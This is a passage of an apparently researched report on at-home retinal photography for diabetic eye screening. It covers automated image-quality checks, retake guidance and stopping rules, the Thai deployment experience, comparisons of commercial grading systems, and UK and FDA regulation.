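Several differences could explain the gap between 96% at home and 72% in the clinic. Dogan and colleagues point to their patients' more complicated eye disease, and to the home device's established training and fixed tabletop design. The home users also had five weeks to practise, while the veterans had a few attempts during a clinic visit. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the home figure is a percentage of people and the clinic figure is a percentage of eyes.

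### Why success with OCT does not carry over directly

OCT is easier to do on oneself than colour photography because its near-infrared light passes through a hazy lens better and does not narrow the pupil. A person can therefore make several attempts in a row, whereas each flash of a colour camera narrows the pupil and makes the next photograph harder to take.

The home scan also covers much less of the retina than a photograph does. *Longitudinal Validation of the Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Home OCT* gives the scan's field as 10 by 10 degrees, about one-sixteenth the area of a 45-degree circular photograph. If the scan is centred on the fovea, it reaches only 5 degrees to each side and misses the optic disc, about 15 degrees away. Such a scan could be perfect for monitoring fluid but would be useless for finding new vessels on the disc.

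Motivation differs as well. Patients with wet macular degeneration know that their disease threatens their sight, and a daily scan soon becomes a habit. Most people who attend diabetic screening have no symptoms and need photographs only every year or two, so they would almost be beginners again at each session.

Wet macular degeneration, however, damages central vision, which makes it harder to look steadily at a target. If people with the disease can align themselves with a device at home, many people with diabetes and good eyesight should be able to do so too. The OCT trials are therefore good evidence that older people can follow instructions and position their own eyes, but weak evidence about how many of their colour photographs would be gradable.

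### Colour photographs at home

Research on home colour photography of the retina is at an early stage. *Clinical Applications and Future Directions of Smartphone Fundus Imaging*, a 2024 review, describes retinal selfies as having significant potential for monitoring disease remotely. *Development of a Mobile Application for at-Home Analysis of Retinal Fundus Images* (2025) presents an app that would let people photograph their retinas with a small lens on their phone, upload the images and track measurements of their eyes over time. Neither paper tested how many people can take a gradable photograph at home.

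Pupil size is a practical obstacle. The selfie camera needed pupil-dilating drops, which the study team gave at the hospital but patients would have to put in themselves at home. The selfie team considered this acceptable, citing a risk of about 1% that the drops would sharply raise eye pressure, even in people anatomically prone to this. The self-aligning camera in Shanghai works without drops, through pupils as small as 2.8 mm, but it is a tabletop machine at a shared site. The selfie team suggested placing cameras in post offices and banks, where one machine could serve many people.

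The hypothetical home example used earlier to compare cutoffs assumed that 40% of photographs would be ungradable. That is higher than any failure rate in the table above, but those rates all come from places with staff nearby. A rate of 40% is plausible for patients without that help, using a hand-held lens on undilated pupils, though nobody has measured it.

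## What should the software tell a lay user, and when should it stop asking?

When a photograph fails, the software should tell the user one thing to change. After about three photographs of the same eye, it should stop asking and pass the problem to a person. Most of the evidence on instant feedback involves trained staff, so this advice for people working alone is partly inferred from how photographs fail.

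### Feedback for trained operators

The most direct test of instant feedback is the DeepDR retake experiment mentioned earlier. Dai and colleagues ran it on 1,294 people over 65. Staff took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc. If the software rated a photograph ungradable, staff used its feedback to retake it. The team allowed only one retake of each photograph because the flash narrows the pupil.

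The software flagged 1,487 of the 5,176 first photographs (28.7%). The retake was adequate in 1,065 of these cases (71.6%), which left 422 poor photographs, or 8.2% of the total.

The next table compares how well DeepDR detected each stage of retinopathy in the 1,487 rejected photographs and in the retakes.

| Stage of retinopathy | Detected, first photographs | Detected, retakes | Correctly ruled out, first photographs | Correctly ruled out, retakes |
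|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild | 78.5% | 87.6% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Moderate | 91.6% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Severe | 86.0% | 75.3% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| Proliferative | 76.2% | 90.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% |

The clearest gain was in mild disease, where the software found more cases without raising more false alarms. For moderate and severe disease, it missed more cases in the retakes but raised fewer false alarms, probably because the cutoffs moved. Dai and colleagues chose the cutoffs to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, apparently separately for each set of photographs. The area under the curve, which does not depend on a cutoff, rose from 0.921 to 0.946 for moderate disease and hardly changed for severe disease. A clinic would keep one cutoff for all its photographs, so the table does not show how many cases a clinic would gain or lose with retakes. The figures for proliferative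 disease could come from as few as 21 photographs, with 16 detected the first time and 19 the second.

The study had no group in which staff retook photographs without the software's feedback, so it cannot show how much the feedback itself helped. Trained photographers check their pictures anyway and would have repeated some of them. A blink rarely spoils two photographs in a row, so a retake without advice would have fixed some faults. The 8.2% figure is also accurate only if the software was right about the 3,689 photographs it accepted the first time.

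### Guidance for people photographing the front of the eye

People at home have followed instant guidance to take a different kind of eye photograph. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in China developed CaptureTumor, a smartphone app to detect cancers on the surface of the eye (HealthDay, 2026). The app gives instructions while the person takes the picture, then classifies what the picture shows as benign or malignant. Of the 614 people who completed the test at home, a laboratory later confirmed cancer in 20, and 19 of those were new diagnoses.

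The result shows that some people can follow such instructions without staff. HealthDay describes no group that used the app without the instructions, so it is unclear how much they improved the pictures. Publicity for the app reached 256,053 people, and only about one in 400 finished the test. Those who did were unusually motivated. Twenty cancers among 614 people is a very high rate for a rare disease, so many of them had probably already noticed something wrong. Their task was also easier than photographing the retina, because a growth on the surface of the eye is visible in a mirror and the phone does not need to line up with the pupil.

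### What refusals cost in Thai clinics

Rejecting a photograph helps only if the person at the camera can do something about it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes clinics where they often could not. The researchers, most of them from Google, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's software to detect diabetic retinopathy. Before that, nurses sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for a result, which the software could, in principle, give in less than 10 minutes.

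Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject anything below a set standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some clinics left the ceiling lights on, which makes the pupils smaller, according to *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter about the study by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. One nurse who could not get a single clean picture took two partial ones and wanted a result from the pair. A human grader in England or Ireland could have combined them.

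The share of people who have a photograph refused can be higher than the share of photographs refused. If nurses took one photograph of each eye and the software refused 20% of the photographs, between 20% and 40% of people would have at least one refused. The figure would be 20% if both of a person's photographs always failed together, and 40% if they never did.

Patients whose image was refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no disease in a refused photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking the picture or trying to edit it. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the software ran on a remote server, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of the morning.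 Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because an immediate referral could take up the patients' time and money, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

In response, the team stopped automatically referring every patient with refused images, and eye specialists began to review those images together with the patients' medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a similar safeguard for 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, in which both specialists and the software read every image. Even so, 31.5% of patients received a referral, a figure that combines ungradable images with eye disease and poor eyesight.

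The problem also occurred outside Thailand. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, cites studies in which between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. In another study, the software classed 36% of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist only 16%. The software therefore rejected at least 20 of every 84 images that the ophthalmologist considered gradable, or about 24%. Referrals in that study rose by 72% when clinics used the software.

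Nurses could see when a refused photograph looked reasonable. A person at home lacks that experience and will probably believe the software, so a needless refusal may make them change something that was already right.

### Which rescue steps can a person do alone?

The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme lists what a screener in England should try, where appropriate, when photographs are inadequate. Much of the list requires a second person in the room.

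| What the screener does | Could a person do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Makes sure the person is in the right position | Yes, if the camera tells them which way to move |
| Takes extra pictures, including one further towards the temple | Yes, if the camera moves the target they look at |
| Photographs around a cloudy area and pieces the clear parts together | Only if the software chooses the angles and combines the pictures |
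| Switches to the small-pupil setting | Not necessary, because the camera can switch itself |
| Follows the local rules on eye drops | Usually not |
| Photographs the front of the eye to show what is in the way | Possibly, if the camera can focus there |

The biggest loss when patients photograph their eyes at home is pupil-dilating drops. In Sri Lanka, Piyasena and colleagues photographed 700 people before and after drops. Both physicians grading the photographs found both eyes ungradable in 84 people (12.0%) before drops and 8 (1.1%) after. Darkness is the nearest substitute, so the software can ask the person to turn off the lights and wait before the first photograph and each retake. This will help a healthy pupil more than one that long-standing diabetes has made stiff.

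Every correction, including darkening the room, is most useful before the first flash, when the pupil is at its widest. A camera that uses near-infrared light to find the eye can check the person's position, gaze and eyelids before the flash, and tell them to move or open their eyes wider without using up an attempt. The person then needs a retake only if the photograph still has faults.

Some of the other difficulties that patients had in the selfie study, such as a weak grip or a stiff neck, were physical problems rather than faults in the photograph. Telling someone whose hands shake to hold still will not help, but a chin rest, a stand or a relative might.

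### Matching the instruction to the fault

The table lists what software could tell someone photographing their own eye. The causes come from the instructions for camera operators and the studies of failed photographs described earlier. The last column is an estimate, not a measured success rate.

| What the software detects | Likely cause | Instruction | Would a retake help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc or fovea missing or too near the edge, rest of the picture sharp | Person looked away from the target | "Look straight at the green light until you see the flash." | Usually |
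| Yellow or orange crescent on one side | Camera off-centre | "Move the camera a little to the left." | Usually, if the direction is right |
| Blue haze around the edge | Camera too far away | "Move a little closer." | Usually |
| Bright reflection in the middle | Camera too close | "Move back a little." | Usually |
| Orange or red, with no detail | Blink | "Blink a few times, then keep your eyes wide open." | Almost always |
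| Pale streaks, or a band hidden at the top or bottom | Eyelashes or eyelid | "Gently lift your upper eyelid with a clean finger." | Often, but less often with a drooping lid |
| Whole picture dark | Small pupil | "Turn off the lights and wait two minutes." | Sometimes |
| Blurred all over, for the first time | Movement or poor focus | "Rest your elbows on the table and keep still." | Often |
| Same haze in two photographs, with the focus correct | Cataract or another cloudy area | No instruction: stop | Rarely |
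| Same spots in photographs of both eyes | Dirt on the lens | "Wipe the lens with the cloth." | Yes, once the lens is clean |

A single quality score cannot fill in this table, because different faults can produce the same score. For example, these three invented photographs all score 10 on the Shanghai scheme described earlier, which subtracts points for artefacts and rejects any total below 12.

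| Photograph | Clarity | Field | Artefacts | What the person should do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The disc is in the picture but the macula is not | 6 | 4 | 0 | Look at the target |
| Well framed, but an eyelid hides about a third of it | 6 | 10 | 6 | Open the eye wider |
| Disc and macula both present, but only the larger vessels are visible | 4 | 6 | 0 | Keep still, or stop if the cause is a cataract |

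Separate scores for the three features would distinguish these photographs but would not fill in every row. A low clarity score could come from movement, a small pupil or a cataract, and an artefact could be an eyelash or dirt. To choose an instruction, the software also needs to know where the fault is, the camera's focus and distance, and what the earlier photographs of both eyes looked like. Repeated haze, for example, is much more informative if the camera confirmed correct focus each time.

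Clinical trials have long recorded why a photograph is poor as well as how poor it is. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* describes a long-running diabetes study whose reading centre gave each set of photographs a quality score. When a set was only fair or poor, staff also recorded whether the reason was technical, such as poor focus or lighting, or lay in the eye, such as a cataract or small pupil. If a clinic kept sending poor pictures, photographers from the centre coached it until the quality was acceptable. A home screening service could likewise coach people by telephone when their photographs keep failing for technical reasons.

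The software should give one instruction at a time, even if the photograph has several faults. It makes sense to start with the eyelid and the person's position, because sharpness is hard to judge when the retina is hidden or badly framed. Spoken instructions are probably better than text on a screen, since the person is looking into the camera, may have just seen a bright flash, and may have poor sight. If the cause of a fault is unclear, "Let's try once more" is better than a confident instruction that may be wrong.

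### When to stop

Retakes become less likely to work after each failure, because the eyes with simple faults gradually pass, leaving those with cataracts or very small pupils.

Let *f* be the share of rejected first photographs whose fault a retake could fix, and *q* the chance that any one retake fixes such a fault. After *n* failed retakes, the chance that the next one works is:

chance = *q* × *f*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*f*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *f*)]

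The fraction *f* is the share of still-failing eyes that a retake could fix. The table shows the results for two invented cases. With a trained operator, *f* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9. For a person alone at home, *f* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.5, because they may misunderstand the instruction or be unable to follow it.

| Attempt | Trained operator | Person alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| First retake | 72% | 35% |
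| Second retake | 26% | 27% |
| Third retake | 3% | 18% |
| Fourth retake | Under 1% | 11% |

I chose the operator's values so that the first retake would work about as often as it did for DeepDR. Staff in that experiment never took a second retake, so it cannot show how quickly the chance of success falls with further retakes. If 72% of the faults were fixable and the first retake fixed them all, a second would never work, but if every fault was fixable, a second would succeed 72% of the time, like the first.

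Another attempt is worthwhile if the chance that it works, multiplied by the value of a gradable photograph, is greater than the trouble of a retake. If a gradable photograph is worth five times that trouble, as in the earlier home example, the chance of success has to be above 20%. In both columns, that means stopping after the second retake, or three photographs in all, which is also the limit in the camera that Silvestrini and colleagues tested.

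If the nearest clinic is hours away, a gradable photograph is worth more. If it is worth ten times the trouble of a retake, the threshold for trying again falls to a 10% chance of success. By that threshold, the trained operator should still stop after two retakes, but the person at home should go on to a fourth. That would mean five flashes in one eye, and the table leaves out narrowing pupils and tiredness, which make later attempts less likely to work. It would be better to stop after three photographs and try again the next day, when the pupil has recovered.

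The software can improve on a fixed limit by using the faults it detects:

- If the same haze appears twice with the focus correct, stop early, because the fault is probably in the eye.
- If the fault is different each time, such as a blink and then a wrong gaze, use all the permitted attempts.
- If the score is just below the cutoff each time, stop and send the photographs to a grader, because the check may be too strict.
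- If the person asks to stop or feels unwell, stop at once.

A flash narrows both pupils, so a person who has had three flashes in the right eye should rest in the dark before starting on the left.

### What to tell the person after the last attempt

Repeated failure at home is weaker evidence that retakes won't help than repeated failure in a clinic. In the invented example, retakes could still fix about 37% of the eyes that failed three times at home, compared with 4% of those that failed with a trained operator. Many of the home users would need help with the camera more than they needed a specialist.

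A trained grader should therefore first look at every photograph, as the Thai study began to do. The grader may be able to find one that is good enough, combine the clear parts of several, or notice disease that needs urgent attention. The software should send all the attempts because the last is not always the best. It should also send its record of the faults, the instructions and the number of attempts, which would replace the notes that English graders get from a screener.

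If the grader can't use the photographs, the person needs another kind of appointment. If the photographs have technical faults, the person could visit a site where staff take them, using pupil-dilating drops if necessary. If they all show the same haze, the person could go straight to a slit-lamp examination, which would also pick up a cataract that needs treatment.

Whatever the next step, the message should make clear that nobody has checked the eye yet. It could read: "We could not get a clear picture of your left eye. This does not mean that something is wrong, but the eye still needs to be examined." The software should never replace this with "no problem found", and it should not leave the unchecked eye out of a report that gives good news about the other one. It also should not suggest a diagnosis, because a few bad photographs from a beginner are weak evidence of cataract or retinopathy.

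The same care applies to photographs that pass. The software can accurately say "This picture is clear enough to send to a grader", but not "Your eye looks good". Some checks accept photographs that human graders can't use. In the second phase of *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software accepted 46 of them, including all 21 with cataract. If the software had reported on disease straight away, people with cataract could have received results based on photographs too poor to support them.

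Before the first photograph, the software should ask about sudden loss of vision or a sudden shower of dark spots. It should tell anyone with either symptom to get urgent medical care rather than wait for a retake or a routine appointment. Both can be signs of bleeding inside the eye, which can itself spoil the photograph.

The screening service should book the follow-up appointment itself and check that the person attended. In the Liberian study, most of the people referred did not have the examination, even though an optometrist had referred them face to face.

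## How should a quality check be tested and regulated before patients rely on it?

A trial of a quality check should count everyone who sits down at the camera, including people who never get an accepted photograph. Many published accuracy figures leave those people out, which makes a system look better than it would be in use. There seem to be no rules specifically for checks that guide people photographing their own eyes. The closest rules and reviews mostly concern software that detects disease in photographs taken by staff.

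### Accuracy when failures count

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, and 100 of them have referable disease. The camera fails to get a gradable photograph of 120 people. Among the other 880, disease-detecting software finds 90% of those with referable disease, and its maker publishes that figure as the sensitivity.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have disease and 120 fail the quality check. If failure and disease are unrelated, 12 of the 100 people with disease fail the check. The software finds disease in 90% of the other 88, so a clinic that sends home everyone who fails finds about 79 of the 100. A clinic that refers all 120 for an examination finds about 91, provided that they all attend and the examination misses nothing.

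The next table drops the assumption that failure and disease are unrelated. In every row, 120 of the 1,000 people have no gradable photograph.

| People with disease who have no gradable photograph | Disease found if failures go home | Disease found if all failures have an examination |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 of 100 | 85 | 91 |
| 12 of 100 | 79 | 91 |
| 24 of 100 | 68 | 92 |

Referring everyone whose photographs fail the check makes the result almost independent of how disease and failure are linked. This helps because studies of people with ungradable photographs are too weak to show what that link is. However, 108 people without referable disease also have an examination. If the software correctly clears 90% of healthy people with gradable photographs, the clinic clears only 79% of healthy people overall.

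The total of 91 also depends on attendance. In the Liberian study, about 30% of the people referred had the examination. At that rate, the clinic would find only three or four of the 12, and the total would be about 83.

A quality check can change these totals even if the disease-detecting software stays the same. Suppose the check wrongly accepts the photographs of half of the 120 people, and the software then reports no disease in any of them. Six of these people have disease and get a false all-clear, so the total falls from 91 to 85. The published sensitivity is still 90%, because it was measured on gradable photographs.

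### Eight systems on the same photographs

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. Trained staff had taken the photographs after giving patients eye drops. The team also invited the makers of 17 other systems, but they did not take part, in some cases perhaps because they feared poor results.

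The team wanted to know whether software could decide which visits need a human grader, so they counted a result as positive if the system detected retinopathy, called the photographs "not assessable" or failed to process them. This is sensible for sorting photographs, because a person then looks at every failure that the software recognises. But the main results do not show how many positives were photographs the system could not assess or process, so readers cannot tell how well it checks quality and how well it detects disease.

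Rudnicka and colleagues give each system's sensitivity in two ways, first for visits with referable disease only, and then with the addition of visits that human graders finally recorded as ungradable (about 5,620 of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, or 2.8%). The first column of figures below is an estimate, based on the difference between the two, of how many of the ungradable visits each system flagged. It should be accurate to within a percentage point or two.

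| System | Ungradable visits flagged | Referable disease flagged | People with no retinopathy flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EyeArt | 96% | 98.2% | 26.4% |
| NEC | 84% | 98.7% | 61.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 77% | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| DRISTi | 65% | 87.2% | 38.9% |
| OphtAI | 56% | 89.8% | 13.2% |
| Retmarker | 56% | 83.7% | 18.2% |
| Remidio | 51% | 87.0% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 36% | 84.2% | 4.3% |

MONA raised the fewest false alarms, but it gave a negative result for almost two-thirds of the ungradable visits, or about 3,600. If a clinic used it to choose which visits need a human grader, most of those people would return to routine screening even though no grader could have ruled out disease. Graders often disagree about poor photographs, so some of these may have been readable, but disagreement is unlikely to explain why one system flagged 36% of the visits and another 96%.

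NEC flagged 84% of the ungradable visits, but it also flagged 61% of people with no retinopathy, so the 84% is probably partly a result of flagging most people. EyeArt flagged more of the ungradable visits and fewer than half as many people with no retinopathy.

False alarm rates also differed between groups of patients, by 0.5 to 44 percentage points within a single system. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 and over. It flagged 54% of White people and 38% of Black people, while EyeArt flagged 36% of White people and 48% of Black people. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias found in one system will appear in another, or run in the same direction.

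Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that cataracts and small pupils explain the poorer performance in the oldest group. Every system had high sensitivity for the more severe stages of retinopathy, usually varying by less than two percentage points between groups. Testing only for missed severe disease would have hidden most of the differences.

### The 2026 UK review

In 2024, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, received a proposal for software to replace the first human grader of each set of photographs in England. Human graders would still see every set that the software flagged or could not read, plus a random 10% of those it cleared.

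*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (UK NSC, 25 March 2026), a review by outside researchers, concludes that there is enough evidence to try the software in the working programme and measure the results. Some systems were accurate enough, but the reviewers did not find the evidence they needed on patient benefits or cost.

The review focused on seven studies that compared commercial systems with human graders. Three systems from the London study, EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC, matched the human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, with no sign of bias by age or ethnicity. They also flagged the most ungradable visits in the table above. All three were worse than human graders at clearing people without referable disease.

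A common weakness of these studies was leaving enrolled patients out of the analysis. One German study enrolled 1,802 people but analysed only 1,145 for one system and 1,618 for another. The reviewers rated it at high risk of bias partly because it analysed fewer than 90% of the patients. Some of the missing patients may not have had failed photographs, but readers can't tell how either system would have performed on the full group.

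The review also found no study that compared final grades from a pathway starting with software against those from a fully human one, and none that measured whether patients kept more of their sight. Similarly, a developer can show that a quality check agrees with graders without showing that anyone gets an earlier diagnosis.

UK NSC (2026) held a public consultation on the review from May to 3 August. When it closed, the committee still did not recommend automated grading, and it does not appear to have published an updated recommendation by early December 2026. Scotland, which uses iGradingM, is still the only part of the UK with automated grading.

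### How US regulators treated unreadable images

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken at ordinary doctors' clinics. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision.

The trial is a useful model for testing with inexperienced users. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received one four-hour training session. If the software detected insufficient quality, it gave feedback to help them try again. A certified photographer then photographed each patient with a different camera after eye drops and took an OCT scan. Independent readers graded these images without seeing the software's result, so the reference grade did not depend on the novices' photographs.

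Of 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. The independent readers could not grade the images of 40, and another 33 had no usable result from IDx-DR. The FDA's main figures cover the remaining 819. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%.

The summary gives two success rates for the same trial because they have different denominators. The 819 people are 92% of everyone who completed the procedures, but 96.1% of those whose comparison images the readers could grade. The higher rate is the fairer measure of the software because the lower one also counts people whose comparison images could not be graded. Neither rate includes the eight people who did not finish.

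The sensitivity figure depends on how the 33 people without a result are counted. If disease was as common among them as among the 819 with one, about eight had it. Sensitivity falls to 84%, just under the trial's 85% target, if those eight are counted as missed, and rises to about 88% if they are counted as referred. The 33 were not a random sample, because they differed from the others in lens status, which covers cataract and cataract surgery.

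To protect patients who get no result, the FDA had the label require staff to retest or refer them immediately. The label also warns that a person who gets no result after drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as cataract.

The authorisation also created a category for retinal diagnostic software, with special controls, which are requirements that every product in the category must meet. Several bear directly on photograph quality:

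- The maker must test the software under the conditions in which people will use it.
- Clinical data must show how much results vary with the user and the camera.
- The maker must provide training in taking good photographs, and test how the training affects users' performance.
- The label must explain how to get good photographs and warn about what can spoil them.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a later version of the software, for which "diagnosability", or how often patients get a result, was a main measure alongside sensitivity and specificity. A maker that has to report diagnosability can't raise its sensitivity by refusing more photographs without anyone noticing.

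In 2021, the FDA cleared an update that changed the steps for taking photographs, according to Innolitics. The company supplied no new clinical data and relied on the original trial and a usability study in which untrained operators took photographs of sufficient quality. Relying on this evidence may be reasonable when clinic staff take the photographs, but the original trial provides little evidence about photographs that patients take themselves.

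### The rules for imaging at home

The FDA created another category in May 2024, when it authorised Notal Vision's home OCT device. The category has its own special controls and covers prescription devices that patients use to image their own eyes at home, so a doctor can monitor a disease between regular appointments. Innolitics' *Notal Vision Home Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) System* reproduces the agency's summary.

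The summary describes the evidence behind the first authorisation, including tests of light safety, software, security and ease of use. In the ease-of-use test, 20 patients worked alone and 17 with a caregiver. They learned from an on-screen tutorial and written instructions, and none made an error on a critical task. This test was a simulation, and patients had more trouble at home. In the five-week trial, 120 of 180 participants contacted technical support, and 31 needed a replacement device.

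The trial's main analysis counted ungradable home scans against the device, but it left out 38 of the 198 people enrolled, including at least 13 who had trouble taking scans or getting good enough ones. Several others who were left out had no adequate pair of home and clinic scans to compare.

About 97% of the participants were White. The label therefore warns that data are limited for patients of African, Asian or Hispanic descent, and for people with vision worse than 20/80. It also warns doctors that poor scans may be unreliable, and the doctor's display marks these scans in red. Patients do not see the scans, so the maker did not have to explain doubtful ones to them.

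### Which rules would cover a self-capture camera?

Neither American category fits a camera for screening at home. The table applies the categories' published definitions to four possible products. The FDA would decide how to classify each product, and it could create a new category, as it did for IDx-DR and the home OCT device.

| Product | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check inside disease-detecting software, used by staff | Retinal diagnostic software | Well, because IDx-DR has such a check |
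| The same software, with patients taking the photographs in a clinic | Retinal diagnostic software | Partly, but IDx-DR's authorisation covers only healthcare providers using one camera model |
| Home camera that monitors a known retinal disease between appointments | Home monitoring devices | Well, if a doctor prescribes it and uses its measurements |
| Home camera that checks quality and sends photographs to a screening grader | Neither | Badly, because it neither detects disease nor monitors a known one |

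A quality check can put patients at risk even when a human grader makes the medical decision, because it determines which photographs the grader receives and whether patients think they have finished. If it accepts a useless photograph, the delay could be as harmful as a missed diagnosis. Regulators should therefore assess the check together with the camera, the instructions and the arrangements for people who can't take a usable photograph.

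In the UK, permission to sell a device is separate from the decision to use it in screening. The systems in the London study had, or were waiting for, a European safety mark for medical devices, but the screening committee did not recommend them. A quality check that helps a trained screener would probably need no change to the programme. Letting patients take their own photographs would presumably need its own review, because it would remove the screener, who is responsible under English rules for judging whether photographs are adequate.

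British rules for medical AI may soon change. In October 2026, ministers backed an independent commission's recommendations in full, according to *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) from the MHRA, which regulates medical devices. The MHRA also opened the next phase of its AI Airlock, a scheme for testing medical AI with regulators.

### A test plan

The trial should recruit people who are due for routine screening, without excluding those with cataract, shaky hands or poor sight. Participants should use the camera where the maker intends people to use it, with only the help that ordinary users would have. If that help includes a telephone line, the researchers should record every call.

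To measure what the advice adds, a trial could randomly assign people to three versions of the camera. One would take a fixed number of photographs without comment, one would say only "Please try again", and one would name a specific thing to change. The main result would be the share of people with a gradable set of photographs for both eyes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% between two versions would require about 350 people in each group.

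The camera should save every photograph, including those the check refuses. At least two graders should judge each photograph and then each eye's full set, without knowing what the check decided. The researchers could then calculate how often the check refuses a good first attempt, which the Verily study could not show. Soon after participants photograph themselves, a trained operator should photograph all of them again using pupil-dilating drops. Anyone whose new photographs fail should have a slit-lamp examination. This would show how much disease was present among the people whose own photographs failed.

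The researchers should then account for every person. Here is an invented example:

| What happened | People |
|---|---:|
| Started | 1,000 |
| Left without taking a photograph | 50 |
| Check refused at least one eye after all attempts | 250 |
| Check accepted both eyes | 700 |
| Accepted, but graders could not use at least one eye | 60 |
| Refused, but graders could use both eyes | 70 |
| Needed another examination | 290 |
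| Attended that examination | 200 |

A company could truthfully advertise that 91% of the people whose photographs the check accepted had gradable ones (640 of 700), even though only 71% of those who started had gradable photographs of both eyes (710 of 1,000). After follow-up, 910 people had a full assessment and 90 did not. The number without one matters most to a screening programme, and a trial that ends once the photographs are taken cannot measure it.

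In a trial, the researchers would offer the extra examination to everyone, so they should record attendance at ordinary appointments in a later phase, when the service runs normally. A quick result may encourage people to attend. People who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as the comparison group, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). It is unknown whether the message "we could not get a clear picture" would prompt people to attend in the same way.

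The researchers should report all of these results separately by age, ethnicity and cataract, with cataract diagnosed at an examination rather than guessed from a hazy photograph. If the check catches about 90% of ungradable photographs, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 ungradable photographs per group. The Verily study had 21 in total. If a fifth of first photographs are ungradable, each group needs about 700 people, counting one eye each.

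Comparing how well a system detects rare, severe disease across groups takes a very large sample. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed 200,000 screening visits to compare detection of proliferative retinopathy precisely enough across three ethnic groups. A trial of a quality check can't be that large, so programmes would have to keep comparing detection across groups after launch.

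Testing should also continue because makers update their software. The UK reviewers recommend continued monitoring for this reason, and suggest that human graders temporarily review more of the photographs that software clears. For a quality check, graders should also review a regular sample of the refused photographs. Otherwise, if an update made the check too strict, the service would see only that more people were failing and might blame the users.
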